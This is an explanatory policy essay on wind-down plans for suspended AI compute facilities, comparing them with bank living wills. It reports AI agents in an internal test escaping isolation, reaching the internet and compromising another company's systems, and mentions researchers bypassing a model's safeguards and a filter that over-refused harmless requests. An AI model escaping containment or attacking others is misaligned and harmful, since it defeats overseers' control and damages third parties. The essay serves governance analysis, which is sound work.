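# Wind-Down Plans and Customer Transition for a Suspended Compute Facility

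## Why a data center might be suspended, and what happens without a plan

A compute facility is a large data center, or a cluster of machines within one, that trains or runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of these sites also rent out ordinary computing, so the same site may train a chatbot and store a hospital's records. Members of the US Congress have begun to propose licenses for advanced AI, and a regulator that can grant a license will sometimes need to suspend one. If the license covers a whole facility, the suspension stops all work there, including that of customers who had no part in the violation.

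A wind-down plan, one answer to that problem, is a document and a set of tested arrangements, made in advance, for stopping the facility in an orderly way. Large banks already have to write a similar plan, called a living will, that explains how the bank could fail without wider damage. No country appears to have such a rule for compute. The evidence on how such a rule might work comes from banking, cloud failures, government bans on technology suppliers, and a single suspension of AI services in June 2026.

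A regulator might suspend a whole facility because the company running it hid a large training run or let someone steal model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. The company might also have lost control of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) running on its machines. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes such a case. In July 2026, during an internal test at the AI developer OpenAI, some 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If the attack had been harder to stop from outside, the only remedy might have been to switch off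 the machines the agents were running on.

### Who is inside, and what the machines are doing

At least five parties have a stake in a typical site:

- The owner holds the land and the building, and may be a property company that never touches a server.
- The operator runs the facility and would hold the license.
- A cloud reseller rents capacity in bulk and sells it on in smaller pieces, or sells access to another company's model.
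- An AI developer trains models there, offers them to users, or both.
- The end user sends a question to a model, or opens a patient's file, usually with no idea which building the machine is in.

One company can have several of these roles. Amazon, for instance, runs data centers, resells models from the AI developer Anthropic, and is a major investor in Anthropic. "Customer" means anyone who rents computing or storage at the site, from a frontier AI developer to a hospital. An order to the operator may affect a hospital through a chain of two or three contracts, and the operator may never have heard of the hospital.

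One kind of work a suspension can interrupt is training, in which thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) run in lockstep for weeks or months on one model. An operator can halt a training run without anyone outside noticing that day, but the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, a saved state from which the run can resume.

Serving a model, or inference, means using a finished model to answer users' requests. Users notice an interruption within seconds, but a developer that keeps the weights at a second site can answer requests from there if it has enough spare chips.

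Ordinary hosting, which covers databases, websites and payment systems, is often the hardest to move quickly, partly because the data change constantly. A copy of a hospital's records made last night won't include this morning's patients, and the program that reads those records may depend on a dozen other services in the same building. A program or service, together with the data it needs, is called a workload.

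On a hypothetical 300-megawatt (MW) campus, one AI developer uses 200 MW, and 40,000 rented GPUs use another 80 MW, at 2 kilowatts each including cooling. The remaining 20 MW, less than 7% of the total, runs a general cloud that hosts ambulance dispatch, hospital records and benefit payments. Cloud customers store 60 petabytes there, and the outbound link carries 400 gigabits a second at 70% use. If a regulator worried about the AI developer could only shut down the whole campus, doing so would also cut off these public services.

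### Suspension, revocation and insolvency

A suspension is a temporary order to stop operating, after which the facility may reopen. Revocation ends the license permanently. Insolvency means the operator cannot pay its debts, which can happen even if nobody has found anything wrong with what the machines were doing. An insolvent operator's creditors may well want to keep the servers running, since running servers earn money.

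A suspended operator may be solvent. Lack of money played no part in the June 2026 interruption at Anthropic. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion and that it had just filed confidentially for a public listing.

Whether the operator is solvent probably affects what it and its customers want. This is an inference from their incentives, as there is no record of facility suspensions to check it against. An operator that expects to reopen in three weeks would want its customers to wait, so it has reasons to call the suspension brief, keep their data where it is, and avoid helping them move to a competitor. A benefits agency that must pay people on Monday would rather leave immediately. The operator also has to keep things that a company closing for good could give up, such as the staff who know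 the cooling system and the checkpoints of unfinished training runs. If the suspension goes on too long, a solvent operator can become insolvent because it must keep paying for loans and power contracts without revenue.

### What the law allowed in December 2026

No US federal law appears to require a compute facility to hold an AI license, so a regulator has no such license to suspend. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement. Companies may offer a new model for government cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The order's section on frontier (most capable) models disclaims any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on their development. Perez, who quotes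 the clause, adds that the order does not settle who may halt a model already in use. The clause covers models, not facilities, and binds only the executive branch, so Congress could still require licenses for either.

A later, even weaker accord is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls. On December 3 the government and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside auditors. The accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

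Several bills would go further. None of them is law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most useful source for planning an orderly stop. Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is also a sponsor, and the bill came a few days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would cover companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop.

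The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account and shut the system down. After a "covered incident" the Secretary could order any of those steps. Such incidents include a system's loss of control, its concealment of what it is doing from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million of damage. On receiving an order, the company would have three duties, each to be carried out "as soon as practicable":

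- preserve the model weights and telemetry (the system's operating records);
- tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, to the extent practicable;
- confirm to the Secretary that it has complied.

The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

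The bill contains real duties of notice and preservation, but its provisions on continuity are much weaker. When writing the rules, the Secretary is required only to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a graduated approach, which could include slowing a system down or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill has no requirement to file a plan, no minimum notice and no conditions for lifting an order. Its duties apply to AI systems and the companies that offer them. An operator that only rents out racks and power would fall outside the definition, although a big cloud reseller that offers a developer's model through its own service might fall inside it.

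Another gap in the Kill Switch Act is that the Secretary must find that an incident *has occurred*. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would allow earlier action. According to a section-by-section summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination. The stated purpose of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI, so the target is again the model. But at the example site, an order against development could idle much of the developer's 200 MW and leave the other 100 MW running, which is close to a partial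 suspension in practice.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that were competing by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require models to be licensed before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who released an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under that draft, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. The department's AI testing center could also limit the "inputs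 to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input, so this looks like the closest any of the three bills comes to regulating computing hardware. *The strongest AI bills yet* describes no power to close a facility in any of the bills, and no duty to keep bystanders' services running.

One federal proposal, Sen. Mark Warner's data center bill (S.5054), does address buildings. It would apply to facilities with a power demand of 25 MW or more, whether or not they do AI work. According to King & Spalding, operators would have to disclose information about water, electricity, backup generation and land use. A planner could use some of this, especially the backup power figures, but the bill covers only disclosure and taxes and doesn't address halting a site.

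California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and companies operating large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run such models. Operators would therefore have needed a way to stop one customer without stopping the rest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

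The picture abroad is much the same. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to be able to stop. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume, which together make up most of what a wind-down plan covers. The EU AI Act legally requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. This requirement applies to product design and does not specify what a safe halt would mean for other people's workloads in the same building. The count of seven depends on which instruments are chosen and what counts as binding, so it deserves less weight than the finding that none gives a complete account.

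Perez also proposes an emergency authority to order interruption "at the infrastructure layer", which would directly affect operators. If lawmakers adopted this, the power to stop a facility could exist before any duty to plan for a suspension.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States government has already suddenly stopped one widely used AI service. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity, and Claude Fable 5, the same new underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Two days later, Amazon showed administration officials a report on how its researchers had bypassed some of those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials.

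On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. That deadline, which rests on this one source, would have passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still up. The written order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the order.

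The order barred access to the two models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company switched both models off for everybody. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

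The government never published the order, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 the most likely legal basis. Under that act, the department can privately tell a company that it needs an export license for a particular activity. It had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime." If so, the regime had no published conditions, appeal route or provision for customers.

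Those customers had no time to prepare. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes developers finding automated work frozen partway through and companies rushing to replace Fable with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Fable had been public for three days. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used it to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, and a job like that is awkward to leave half done. Some subscribers also lost most of a free trial that was due to run until June 22. Nobody seems to have published a count of the interrupted jobs or an estimate of their cost.

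Whether the danger justified the order is still disputed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access itself. Anthropic later tested the reported technique on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same software flaws.

The return came in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to clear Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.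 Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the cutoff, but at first only on Anthropic's own services. People who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Perez points out that current stop rules almost entirely omit this kind of staged reopening tied to evidence, and in June the parties had to improvise one.

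The June episode stopped two models rather than a whole facility. Access to every other Claude model continued, including Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer whose program failed on Friday night could in principle switch it to an older model from the same company. A facility suspension could remove that fallback, because the older model may run in the same building. It would also affect customers who never used AI, and it would cut off access to their stored data. The June episode is therefore good evidence of how little warning a government may give and how messily a stop can spread, but poor evidence of what a facility suspension would do to a customer such as an ambulance dispatcher.

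### Fast enough and slow enough

Even some critics of the June order want the government to have a similar power, and most of the disagreement is about how a stop should work. The blogger Zvi concluded in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, but holds that the White House "absolutely needs" to be able to have a model taken offline if it has a good reason. Anthropic objected to the order but said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in statute.

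A stop can fail by coming too late or when it isn't needed. Perez illustrates both with escalators. In February 2026 a man fell and was caught in one at a Massachusetts station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. But an escalator that halts for no reason can injure its riders. Perez contrasts this simple stop with that of a process plant, where operators have to shut down equipment in sequence. A compute facility that holds hospital records is probably more like the plant.

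Suppose that agents running on the developer's 200 MW at the example site are breaking into other companies' systems. If the regulator gives the whole site 30 days to close, the attack could continue for those 30 days. Ordering the power off tonight would stop the attack but also shut down ambulance dispatch. No single deadline works for both customers, but it might work to give each one a separate transition period, which is the time between the order and the end of that customer's service. The developer's could be close to zero, while the dispatch service's would have to last until another provider had taken over.

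To shut down the 200 MW without interrupting ambulance dispatch, the operator must be able to cut off that capacity and its network links separately, and must already know which machines run the dispatch system. In June, Anthropic received an order aimed at some of its users, could not distinguish them from the rest, and cut off all users within hours. An operator that starts looking for the dispatch servers only after an order arrives will probably also cut off every customer.

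## What bank living wills require and how they fared in 2023

Bank regulators faced a version of this problem in 2008. They could let a large financial company fail, harming everyone who dealt with it, or use public money to keep it running. That March the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped rescue the securities firm Bear Stearns. In September a larger rival, Lehman Brothers, went bankrupt, and panic soon spread to money market funds, which savers had thought were as safe as cash. Congress then authorized $700 billion for more rescues.

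US banks have filed living wills since 2012. Congress hoped the plans would spare officials from having to choose between letting a bank collapse and rescuing it. In *Too Scared to Use*, Zhang (2026), a law professor at the University of Michigan, counts 914 plans from 163 institutions by the end of 2023. Zhang argues that regulators ignored the plans when a crisis came in spring 2023.

### Two rules for two kinds of failure

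Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large bank holding companies, the parents that own a bank along with other businesses such as a brokerage, to file plans for their own resolution, meaning how they would be sold, closed or broken up if they failed. Each plan has to work under ordinary bankruptcy law without harming the wider financial system. Congress set the threshold for filing at $50 billion in assets and raised it to $250 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve reviews the plans with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

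The FDIC has a separate rule, 12 CFR 360.10, for the insured bank itself. When an insured bank fails, the FDIC takes it over instead of a bankruptcy court, typically on a Friday evening, and tries to reopen it on Monday morning. Under the current rule, which dates from 2024, banks with at least $100 billion in assets file full plans, and banks with $50 billion to $100 billion file a shorter set of facts. A full plan must include a strategy that gives customers timely access to their insured deposits, according to Reg Report's *Resolution plans will be required for banks with at least $100 billion* (2024). In a speech summarized in FindKnowDo's *FDIC Acting Chair Details Overhaul of Bank Resolution Framework*, Travis Hill, now the FDIC's chairman, said section 165(d) is meant to protect financial stability, while the FDIC's rule covers the practical work of resolving a bank.

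Both rules are law, although the FDIC has waived parts of its own since 2025 and is now rewriting it.

The eight largest US banking groups have to file under both, and all eight have chosen the same strategy for section 165(d), which bankers call a single point of entry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026) explains that only the parent company would file for bankruptcy, while the bank and the other subsidiaries would stay open. The parent's shareholders and unsecured creditors would take the losses.

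A compute regulator would want something similar, to stop the developer's 200 MW and leave the general cloud running. That would probably be harder to arrange, because a holding company and its bank are already separate legal entities, while two tenants of one campus may share a substation, a cooling loop and a login system.

### What a plan contains

Bank plans start by identifying critical operations, core business lines and material entities. A critical operation is one whose disruption would threaten the financial stability of the United States. A core business line is one whose failure would seriously damage the company's own revenue, profit or value. A material entity is a company within the group that is very important to a critical operation or core business line.

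If the example site borrowed these categories, hosting ambulance dispatch would be a critical operation, renting out 40,000 GPUs would be a core business line, and a subsidiary that employs all the network engineers would be a material entity. Distinguishing harm to the public from harm to the company is useful because dispatch may bring in almost no revenue, so an operator that ranked its customers by revenue would put it near the bottom.

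A full plan then covers what those operations need and how they could survive a failure. Between them, the two regimes ask for roughly this:

- the group's legal structure, including its debts, its main trading partners and any guarantees between its companies;
- shared services, meaning work such as payroll, payments or computing that one company in the group does for the others;
- key staff, and which company employs them;
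- IT systems, and who owns or licenses them;
- a strategy that runs from the moment of failure to the end of the process;
- the obstacles to that strategy and how the bank would deal with them.

The FDIC's 2024 rule goes further by requiring a failure scenario, a valuation, a list of parts of the bank that the FDIC could sell separately, and the results of any exercises the bank has run, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026).

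Zhang cites a government audit of the first three years of living-will filings, which found that banks spent between 55,000 and about a million work hours a year on their plans, at an annual cost of $500,000 to $105 million. A single campus is much simpler than a global bank with thousands of legal entities, so an operator's costs would probably be near the bottom of that range, though this is a guess.

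Under section 165(d), if the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly decide that a bank's plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly resolution, they ask the bank for a new one, normally within 90 days. If the bank still doesn't satisfy them, they can make it hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities. If the problem lasts another two years, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

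The agencies have used some of these powers. In April 2016 they found the plans of five large banks not credible, including those of JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Four of the banks fixed the problems. Wells Fargo fixed only some of its own, so in December the agencies barred it from setting up foreign banking entities or buying nonbank subsidiaries. They lifted the ban the following April, after it revised its plan again. The penalty was narrow and short, but the agencies imposed it purely because the plan was bad, at a time when Wells Fargo was in no danger of failing.

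### Lehman's data centers

A list of shared services becomes important when a company breaks up. Lehman had run as one global business, and its many legal entities shared staff, cash and computer systems. The parent filed for bankruptcy in New York on September 15, 2008, and its main London company went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, the same day. A week later the British bank Barclays completed its purchase of Lehman's North American business, including the New York headquarters, two data centers in New Jersey, and thousands of employees who knew how its operations worked.

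The sale to Barclays rescued part of Lehman but made the rest harder to wind down, because administrators lost ready access to many of the systems and records they needed. They had to negotiate with Barclays for information about Lehman's own trades before they could work out which clients owned what. Some clients waited years for their property.

EU law now requires banks to map the services their critical functions depend on and show how those services could continue during a resolution, according to Cleary Gottlieb. This suggests that a compute operator needs to know which customers rely on the same login system, storage and network controls before it turns anything off. If engineers isolate the AI developer by disconnecting a switch that also carries the hospital's records, the hospital will lose access to them even though it isn't named in the order.

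### The test in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served many technology companies, passed $100 billion in assets in 2021 and filed its first plan with the FDIC in 2022. The plan described failure as unlikely and listed several ways to handle it, including selling the bank whole or in parts.

On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it needed to raise money to cover losses. Depositors withdrew billions, and regulators closed the bank on Friday. By Sunday evening the government had promised to protect all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, including those far above the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve also announced an emergency lending program for other banks whose bonds had lost value.

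Zhang writes that regulators threw out the playbook, which seems right about the blanket guarantee and the emergency loans, since they went well beyond an ordinary FDIC resolution. But the FDIC also moved the deposits into a bridge bank, a temporary bank it ran, and about two weeks later sold the deposits and loans to another bank, First-Citizens. This looks much like the whole-bank sale in the plan, only slower. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion. The plan was also written under the FDIC's rule. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $200 billion in assets, fell below the threshold for section 165(d), so its failure is weaker evidence about section 165(d) plans than Zhang suggests.

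A year before Credit Suisse collapsed, the Swiss financial regulator approved the bank's emergency plans and called them ready to implement. When customers fled in March 2023, the authorities arranged a takeover by UBS, Switzerland's other giant bank, instead of using those plans. The Swiss central bank supplied $108 billion in liquidity, and the government offered to cover up to $10 billion in losses. The authorities also wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds and denied its shareholders a vote.

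The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later found that Swiss authorities could have carried out the planned resolution. They preferred a merger because it offered immediate certainty. They also worried about how markets would react if bondholders took the losses, and doubted that customers would trust a bank that had just been through a resolution.

### Why officials left the plans alone

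The first of Zhang's two explanations is that plans for individual firms can't calm a panic that has spread through the whole system. More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so a plan to give customers quick access to insured deposits didn't protect most of the money there. It also did nothing for depositors at similar banks who wondered whether theirs would be next. Zhang argues that the measures that worked in 1933 and 2008, such as deposit insurance and emergency lending to whole markets, covered everyone at once.

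That explanation can't be complete, because Zhang himself considers Credit Suisse an isolated case. He also argues that officials avoid untried tools when a mistake could be disastrous. During a panic, they often can't tell whether they are looking at one badly run bank or the first of many. Wealthy customers are also demanding a rescue, as several investors publicly did over Silicon Valley Bank. Bailouts have worked before, but nobody has ever carried out a living will for a giant bank.

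If so, regulators need practice. Zhang points out that the Federal Reserve needed nine months to set up six emergency lending programs during the 2008 crisis, but launched thirteen in two months during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it could copy the old ones. He would lower the threshold for the Dodd-Frank regime from $250 billion to perhaps $25 billion, so that regulators could learn on banks whose failure would be less frightening. He admits that Congress is unlikely to do this.

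We can only infer how much of this applies to compute. The panic explanation probably matters less, because a hospital whose data center is running normally has no reason to leave when a regulator closes another one. Suspending several facilities at once, however, could leave their customers with nowhere to go. The fear of untried tools seems just as relevant, since no official will want to test a wind-down plan for the first time on a live ambulance service.

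However, a compute facility can rehearse a shutdown more easily than a bank can rehearse a failure. An operator can disconnect one hall at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, find out what breaks, and turn it back on, whereas a bank's depositors would run if it failed even for an afternoon.

### Whether a plan makes the threat believable

Living wills were partly meant to change how banks behave before a crisis. If lenders expect the government to rescue a large bank, they charge it too little for the risks it takes, so it takes more. A believable plan for letting the bank fail should make both the bank and its lenders more careful.

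The same argument is probably the best strategic reason for a compute wind-down plan. An operator whose campus hosts ambulance dispatch can guess that the regulator will hesitate to close it, and might even seek out hospitals and emergency services as tenants for that reason. With a tested plan for moving those tenants, the regulator could carry out a threat of suspension, so the operator would have to take that threat seriously when deciding whether to hide a training run.

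Writing a living will isn't enough if everyone expects officials to ignore it. Zhang thinks the 2023 bailouts destroyed most of the credibility living wills had left.

In AI, by contrast, the US government stopped two of Anthropic's models within hours in June 2026, with no plan for their customers. Officials may be more hesitant to suspend a facility that holds hospital records than to stop models that customers could replace with older ones. But if they are willing to act that quickly, the main benefit of a plan may be limiting the damage from the suspension, and any effect on operators' behavior would be a bonus.

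### Whether planning helps anyway

Defenders of living wills can fairly reply to Zhang that planning can be worth the trouble even if officials drop the chosen strategy. To write a plan, a bank has to find out which of its companies depend on one another, and it may then fix any problems it finds. There is some evidence for this. Four of the five banks that the agencies criticized in 2016 repaired their plans by the end of the year. Zhang himself cites research on a large bank that streamlined its operations because of the living will process. The Swiss authorities also had a workable alternative in March 2023, though they chose not to use it.

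Zhang replies that the pressure to simplify fades. The first few plans may be a burden, but by the tenth or eleventh a bank is mostly editing the previous one. He also doubts that regulators who ignored plans in a real crisis can convincingly tell a bank that its plan isn't credible. He concludes that planning probably improves how banks are run, but only negligibly. Zhang is reasoning from incentives, and there seems to be no good measurement of how much simpler banks have become because of their plans.

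Events after 2023 suggest that the reply is stronger for the facts in a plan than for its strategy. For 2026, the FDIC scheduled tests of how fast banks could fill a virtual data room, a secure website where possible buyers inspect a company's records. Forvis Mazars' *FDIC Updates Resolution Planning Expectations for Large IDIs* (2026) traces these tests to the 2023 failures, when events moved too fast for slow document requests. An accurate list of loans might have helped a bidder that had one weekend to examine a $200 billion bank, while another essay about a hypothetical failure would not have.

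### The FDIC's 2026 proposal

The FDIC first responded to the 2023 failures by asking for more planning, but on June 25, 2026, it proposed to cut the rule back sharply. Hill had said earlier that month that he was "skeptical of the value" of long narrative plans and hypothetical failure scenarios, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. He thinks selling the failed bank over a weekend is generally the best outcome, and that the 2023 failures showed how costly it is to rely on a bridge bank, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill highlights lessons from large bank failures and resolution planning reforms* (2025).

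The proposal would raise the filing threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion, which would cut the number of banks that must file from 48 to 32. Zhang recommends moving in the opposite direction for the Dodd-Frank regime. The proposal would also remove more than half of the required content, including the strategy, the failure scenario, the valuation and the bank's assessment of its own exercises. The FDIC would check only whether a submission contains what the rule requires, and would no longer judge whether it is credible. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the proposal would also remove the enforcement provision.

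The FDIC wants operational facts instead of hypothetical scenarios. Banks would have to supply a map of their IT architecture, describe how they depend on affiliates from day to day, and identify key staff who also work for another company in the group. They would also list the times each day when they stop processing deposits and loans, because the FDIC has to know when it can halt or redirect the movement of money.

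Those cut-off times matter because closing a bank partway through the day can leave payments half finished. In June 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt Bank in the middle of the working day, after it had received currency from its trading partners but before it had paid them in dollars in New York. Other banks stopped settling trades until they could be sure of payment, and the disruption spread around the world. Zhang thinks a plan that fixed the time of closure could have helped. Similarly, a data center operator that cuts power halfway through a run of benefit payments may leave the agency unsure who has been paid, and waiting an hour could avoid that.

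A separate proposal would replace compulsory testing with a voluntary test for large banks, rewarded by a discount on deposit insurance. A bank would get at least four weeks' notice, then have 48 hours to fill a data room with everything a bidder would need. It would get no credit for a partial result. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), passing would earn a discount of half a basis point, or 0.005% of the amount on which the FDIC charges the bank. A bank assessed on $200 billion would save about $10 million a year. It could save the same amount again by giving the FDIC temporary access to its data, so that the agency can build systems to handle the data in a real failure. Sullivan & Cromwell add that the proposal does not discuss the cybersecurity risks of either arrangement. Those risks would concern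 a compute operator whose data room contained a full map of the machines holding a developer's model weights.

In early November the FDIC also proposed to drop a 2016 rule requiring banks with two million or more deposit accounts to be able to identify their insured depositors within 24 hours of failing. The agency thinks its own systems can now do this, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

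None of these changes appears to be final. Comments on the June proposals closed on August 31, and the FDIC does not seem to have published a final rule by early December. The board's November 17 votes concerned custodial deposits and the insurance fund's reserve target, according to EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026). The 2024 rule therefore remains law, although the FDIC has exempted every covered bank from filing under it in 2027. Section 165(d) planning continues for now, and the agencies sent feedback on 15 more organizations' plans in September. But Hill said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that the FDIC also wants to reconsider parts of that regime.

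The FDIC has handled more than 3,500 bank failures since 1933 and can write its own strategy if banks give it good information, so the proposal does not imply that strategies are useless. EU authorities already write the plans themselves from data that the banks supply. A compute regulator would start with no such experience. If it collected facts from operators but did not ask for a strategy, it might find on the day of an order that nobody had thought through what to switch off first.

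### What carries over to compute

These comparisons are inferences from banking.

| What banks have | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A map of critical operations, shared services, systems and staff | Yes | An operator can trace its customers' dependencies in much the same way. |
| A timed test of handing over information | Yes, with a shorter deadline | Zhang's bankers had a weekend in March 2023, while the June 2026 order took effect immediately. |
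| Penalties for a plan that isn't credible | Yes, if licenses exist | A regulator could limit an operator's growth until it produced a better plan. |
| A closing time chosen to limit damage | Partly | Benefit payments can finish first, but an attack in progress can't wait. |
| A sale over a weekend | Rarely | A new owner might help if the operator's management is at fault. If the site itself is the problem, it can't simply carry on under a new name. |
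| An insurance fund | No | Banks pay into a fund that covers the cost of failures, and compute has no equivalent. |
| An agency with long experience of failures | Not yet | No regulator appears to have carried out an orderly suspension of a compute facility. |

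## Writing the duty: who files a plan, what it contains and who tests it

Britain has the closest existing model for a wind-down duty. In November 2024 the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued rules for "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Each supplier must have arrangements to end an important service in an orderly way and return customers' data. The rule applies no matter why the service ends, and the regulators' guidance (Bank of England, 2024) includes sanctions and enforcement action among the possible reasons.

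The first suppliers came under these rules on July 13, 2026. They belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The duty is law, but it covers only services to British financial firms, so a hospital on the same servers gains no rights from it. It also applies when a service ends rather than when it stops temporarily. A legislature could still borrow much of the wording for compute facilities. It would have to choose its own thresholds and deadlines, and any suggested numbers are guesses until somebody tries them.

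### Who has to file

Electrical power is the easiest threshold to check, because the utility already has the figure. South Korea uses a power threshold in a law on disaster plans, which it tightened after a data center fire in October 2022 knocked out the services of Kakao, a large internet company. Asia Business Daily reports that the law covers companies that had sales of at least 10 billion won (about $7.6 million) the year before and whose data centers have at least 40 MW of power capacity or 22,500 square meters of computer rooms.

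A 40 MW threshold would cover a 200 MW training campus whose only customer is one AI developer, but it would miss a 3 MW public-sector cloud that runs a county's ambulance dispatch. According to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, Britain's bill had much lower thresholds for its security duties, at 1 MW for most data centers and 10 MW for "enterprise" ones, which generally serve only their owner. A 1 MW threshold would cover both sites, but also many buildings that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

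Computing capacity is closer to the reason for licensing, since a regulator worries about what the chips can train. If the developer's chips at the example site draw 2 kilowatts each, like the rented ones, its 200 MW can power about 100,000 GPUs. Because chips improve, a limit set in operations per second would cover smaller sites each year, while a limit set in number of chips would exempt more computing capacity. Neither would cover the county's cloud, which may have no GPUs.

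Counting customers is the worst way to decide who must file a plan, because the training campus has one customer, the county cloud has perhaps a dozen, and a reseller with 5,000 clients might count as a single customer. South Korea applies a similar test to online platforms, which must plan for disasters if they have ten million daily users or 2% of the country's traffic. In August 2023 the test covered 15 companies, including Netflix's Korean arm, according to w.media's *Korea Unveils 15 Companies Subject to Disaster Management Obligations* (2023). Critics say it includes services that have little to do with safety.

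The South Korean government did not hold its own data center in Daejeon to the standards it had imposed on private companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Strict Regulations for Private Sector*. The center caught fire in September 2025. Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* reported that three days later, officials had restored only 73 of the 647 affected government services.

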